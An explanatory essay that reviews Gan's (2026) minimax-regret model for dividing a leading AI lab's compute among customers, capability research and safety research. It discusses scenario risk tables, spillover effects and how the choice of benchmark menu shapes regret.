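An electricity planner has to buy capacity before knowing how cold the winter will be. A regulator of artificial intelligence could face a similar choice about safety research, without knowing how much protection it will provide. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses minimax regret to decide how much of a leading laboratory's compute (its computing power) should go to such research.

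### Dividing the compute

The laboratory in Gan's model divides its compute among serving customers, capability research to produce stronger models, and safety research to make models less likely to cause harm. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At "full speed", capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent, and the period lasts 18 months. Total compute doubles every six months, so a fixed share provides a growing amount of compute.

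The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. The chance of this in any month, called the hazard, rises as models become more capable. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard by e<sup>−S</sup>. If safety research gets a share s of the compute, S grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)].

At full speed, half of the laboratory's learning comes from watching its models in use, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half depends on compute dedicated to safety research, which has diminishing returns. What the laboratory learns halves the hazard from a given model about every eight months if safety research gets 5 percent of the compute, and about every six months if it gets 14.5 percent.

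The probabilities in the model are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Gan takes them from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals that gives some numbers "for the sake of example". In that example, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under strict safety rules. Gan treats the 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The full-speed shares are also assumptions.

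### What the regulator can afford

The regulator wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe within two limits. Under the service budget, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months at full speed, or about 2.1 months' worth. The deadline requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months late, because a rival might need about a year to catch up.

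Gan assumes that the value of services rises with the square root of customers' compute. If capability research keeps its 50 percent, cutting the customers' share from 45 percent to i therefore costs them

1 − √(i / 45%)

of their services. The budget lets i fall to about 35.2 percent, which raises the safety share from 5 to about 14.8 percent.

The regulator could also take compute from capability research, but this delays better models and the end of the period. How much that delay hurts customers depends on what happens to the research compute afterwards. If it can serve customers at once, which Gan calls full redeployment, their share rises from 45 to 95 percent, so customers lose a lot of compute with each month of delay. With no redeployment, their share stays at 45 percent, and the delay only makes them wait longer for better models.

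### Thirteen states and 11,804 rules

Each rule fixes the shares of compute for the whole period. Gan tries every combination in steps of half a percentage point, with 2 to 50 percent for capability research, 5 to 70 percent for safety research and at least 1 percent for customers. These 11,804 rules form the menu.

The states are 13 descriptions of how safety research works and how long the danger lasts. In three of them, safety work also advances capability, which Gan calls spillover. The regret of rule c in state s is

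risk of c in s − lowest risk of any grid rule that meets both limits in s.

The regulator uses minimax regret to choose among the rules that meet both limits in all 13 states. The table gives the results for the chosen rules, with risk in percent and regret in percentage points.

| State | Risk at full speed | Risk, full redeployment | Regret | Risk, no redeployment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
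| Baseline | 75.0 | 58.1 | 0.00 | 55.3 | 0.10 |
| Safety research a quarter as productive | 97.9 | 96.8 | 0.00 | 96.7 | 0.04 |
| Half as productive | 93.5 | 88.4 | 0.00 | 87.6 | 0.08 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1 | 30.7 | 0.00 | 27.9 | 0.06 |
| Productivity triples during the period | 77.9 | 62.5 | 0.00 | 60.2 | 0.15 |
| Early knowledge loses half its value by the end | 87.4 | 77.1 | 0.00 | 75.5 | 0.12 |
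| Learning grows with total compute | 59.2 | 35.2 | 0.00 | 31.0 | 0.00 |
| Spillover | 75.0 | 58.7 | 5.44 | 56.1 | 4.55 |
| Some danger continues after the period | 95.6 | 84.7 | 0.00 | 81.9 | 0.05 |
| More danger continues | 100.0 | 99.3 | 0.00 | 98.8 | 0.00 |
| Weak productivity, fading knowledge, spillover | 98.6 | 98.1 | 0.24 | 98.1 | 0.17 |
| Half productivity that triples, fading knowledge | 96.7 | 94.5 | 0.00 | 94.3 | 0.06 |
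| Learning grows with compute, spillover | 59.2 | 36.2 | 5.90 | 32.1 | 4.86 |

With full redeployment, the chosen rule gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety research and 35.5 percent to customers. All the extra compute for safety research comes from the customers' share. With no redeployment, the shares are 41, 14 and 45 percent, so the extra compute comes from capability research instead.

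In the ten states without spillover, the chosen rule is always within 0.15 points of the informed choice. The nature of safety research does not affect how fast capability advances or how much customers lose there, so the regulator knows in advance which rules are acceptable on both counts. These rules also rank in almost the same order in all ten states.

The worst regret is 5.90 points with full redeployment and 4.86 without it. Without full redeployment, the best rule funded by customers alone has a worst regret of 8.92 points. All three figures come from the same state, so the result depends on which states Gan included. Anderson and Zachary found a similar dependence for electricity scenarios.

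A rule with low regret can still leave a high risk. In the baseline, the chosen rule leaves a 58 percent chance of catastrophe with full redeployment, and the chance is above 99 percent where more danger continues after the period. Measuring regret in percentage points also hides differences between very dangerous outcomes. With no redeployment and more continuing danger, the chosen rule gives a 1.20 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 0.75 percent for a customer-funded rule with 14.5 percent for safety. The gap is less than half a percentage point, but the chosen rule is 60 percent more likely to avoid catastrophe. Gan notes that measuring regret by hazard instead could rank rules differently in such states.

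### Why spillover causes nearly all the regret

In the spillover states, five units of safety compute advance capability as much as one unit of capability compute. The AI Futures Project uses the same ratio when it assumes that a 25 percent safety share speeds up development as much as an extra 5 percent for capability research. Extra safety work therefore brings better models sooner and ends the period earlier. Customers benefit from both, so they lose less from the safety work.

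One can use Gan's formulas to estimate how much less. With full redeployment, customers lose about 11 percent of their services under the chosen rule if there is no spillover, but only about 7 percent if spillover is the only change from the baseline. A regulator who knew that spillover would occur could raise the safety share to about 19 percent and stay within the budget, which would cut the risk from 58.7 to about 53 percent. Without spillover, the same shares would leave customers with a 17 percent loss, so the regulator cannot commit to them in advance.

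Gan finds that knowing whether spillover is present would reduce the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it at all. This comparison assumes a free and perfect test and covers only these 13 states.

It also depends on counting faster AI development as a benefit to customers. In Gan's model, evidence of spillover is a reason to raise the safety share, because customers gain from the faster development and can therefore give up more compute. The AI Futures Project would respond in the opposite way. It suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it to perhaps 25 percent once the work produces safety progress without too much capability progress. If the budget in Gan's model ignored customers' gains from faster development, the same rules would fit within it with or without spillover, and most of the regret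 would disappear.

### Which options belong in the benchmark

Gan thus uses two menus. The regulator chooses from the rules that meet both limits in every state, but Gan measures regret against every rule that meets them in the true state. Halpern and Leung's proposed method for closed options also measures regret on one menu and chooses from another, but Gan's regulator never had the option of committing to a 19 percent safety share.

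More often, the benchmark and the decision maker have the same menu. In Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), an "oracle" that knows the true state picks from the same policies as the decision maker. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) likewise measures regret against the best policy in the class under study. The benchmark can affect the decision as well as the size of the regret. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) derives different minimax policies for comparisons with an oracle, with treating everyone and with treating nobody.

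An example with invented numbers shows how an option that the regulator is not allowed to choose can reverse its choice. Rules K and L meet the budget in both states, while M meets it only if spillover occurs.

| Rule | Risk without spillover | Risk with spillover | Maximum regret if M doesn't count | Maximum regret if M counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 58 | 60 | 2 | 7 |
| L | 61 | 58 | 3 | 5 |
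| M | over budget | 53 | – | – |

The regulator picks K if the benchmark includes only K and L, but picks L if it also includes M. As a compromise, Halpern and Leung suggest giving closed options less weight when calculating regret. If the regulator multiplied every shortfall from M by a weight below 3/7 (about 0.43), it would choose K again.

In Gan's full-redeployment case, removing the rules that the regulator can't commit to would probably not change the choice. Regret would stay at zero in the ten states without spillover. In the other three, it would probably fall close to zero, because the chosen rule already uses almost all the budget the regulator can safely spend. The 5.90 points of regret therefore come from not knowing how much the regulator can safely spend.

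Gan's benchmark is therefore useful for deciding whether to investigate spillover before fixing the shares. It is harder to defend as a way of choosing among the rules open to the regulator. The argument that the harm was avoidable is weak here, because the regulator could have avoided it only by risking a breach of the budget.

The 8.92 for customer-funded rules uses the same benchmark as the 4.86, so the two are comparable. If the benchmark were also limited to customer-funded rules, the regret of the rule with 14.5 percent for safety would fall from 2.8 points to zero in the baseline state with no redeployment, but its risk would still be 58 percent.

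### A finer grid or a new kind of rule

Neighbouring rules on Gan's grid are tied copies, because a small change in the shares changes the risk only slightly in every state. In the baseline, moving half a percentage point from customers to safety lowers the risk by about 0.7 points. Adding copies this close can raise maximum regret only slightly, so a finer grid should matter little. Without the grid, the best constant rule under full redeployment would put 14.77 percent into safety instead of 14.5, and its baseline risk would be 57.68 percent instead of 58.05.

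That difference of 0.37 points is small compared with 5.90, but it is more than twice the 0.15-point bound for the states without spillover. Gan warns that a rule off the grid "can beat the grid's informed choice by more than the bound". The bound shows what the regulator loses by not knowing the state when the regulator and the benchmark must both use the grid. If both had a finer grid, the regulator could choose 14.77 percent too, and the bound would probably stay small.

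Rules whose safety shares change over time differ substantially from every rule on the grid. One such rule gives 25.8 percent to safety until capability is 30 percent of the way to its endpoint, then 5 percent. Customers lose the same 11.5 percent as under the best constant rule, but the baseline risk is only 52.14 percent. With shares that change at 11 milestones, the risk falls to 51.01 percent. Customers lose little from early safety work because the laboratory has less compute and weaker models at that stage, and the resulting knowledge protects against nearly all the later danger.

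Suppose the benchmark included these rules but the regulator still had to fix constant shares. The regulator's regret in the baseline state would rise from zero to 7.0 points with full redeployment, and from 0.1 to at least 5.2 points without it. Both new figures are above the worst regrets Gan reports for the whole set of states.

The regulator might still choose the same constant rule. In any given state, an added option raises the regret of every constant rule by the same amount, so it cannot displace a rule that is already the best constant rule in every state. Under full redeployment, the chosen rule is the best constant rule in the ten states without spillover, and probably in the other three. With no redeployment, other rules within budget do slightly better in eight of those ten states, so the added option could change the choice.

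If the regulator could also commit to shares that change over time, it would have to decide when to do the safety work. Early work is best in the baseline, but it loses some of its advantage if early knowledge fades or research becomes more productive later. Among the states without spillover, raising safety compute relative to customers' compute over time could be best only in the one that combines both changes with half productivity. These differences in timing don't arise when every rule has constant shares, so the best rules may differ more across the ten states when the menu includes changing shares than they do on Gan's grid.

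The AI Futures Project objects to constant shares because a constant limit on capability research gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The project wants to slow down later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies other kinds of rule in a similar model, including a ceiling on the monthly hazard, which slows development whenever the hazard reaches the limit. A ceiling that causes a 12-month delay in the baseline would cause a 25-month delay if safety research were half as productive, and a 52-month delay if it were a quarter as productive, so a regulator with a 12-month deadline could not commit to it. But with a much larger service budget, the ceiling could still enter the benchmark in the states where it meets the deadline, and raise the regret of the rules that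 the regulator can choose.

Another policy puts all compute into safety research at first and then develops models on the usual schedule. In the baseline, customers lose at least 4.1 percent of five years of services under any version of this policy. The 11.5 percent budget covers only the 18-month period and is equivalent to 0.37 percent of five years of services, so the policy would exceed it and be left out of both menus.

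Gan's allocation paper tests larger service budgets and 12 variants of the model's parameters. Across those variants, regret without spillover is at most 1.13 points, while regret from spillover is between 7.2 and 10.7. But it does not repeat the commitment problem with a finer grid, shares that change over time, pauses or risk ceilings. It also does not limit the benchmark to rules that the regulator could commit to.

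It also leaves out rules that respond to evidence during the period. A regulator could start with a 14.5 percent safety share and raise it if auditors found that safety work was advancing capability. This might reduce the 5.90-point regret, but the extra safety work would start later, when customers lose more from it and it protects against less of the total danger.
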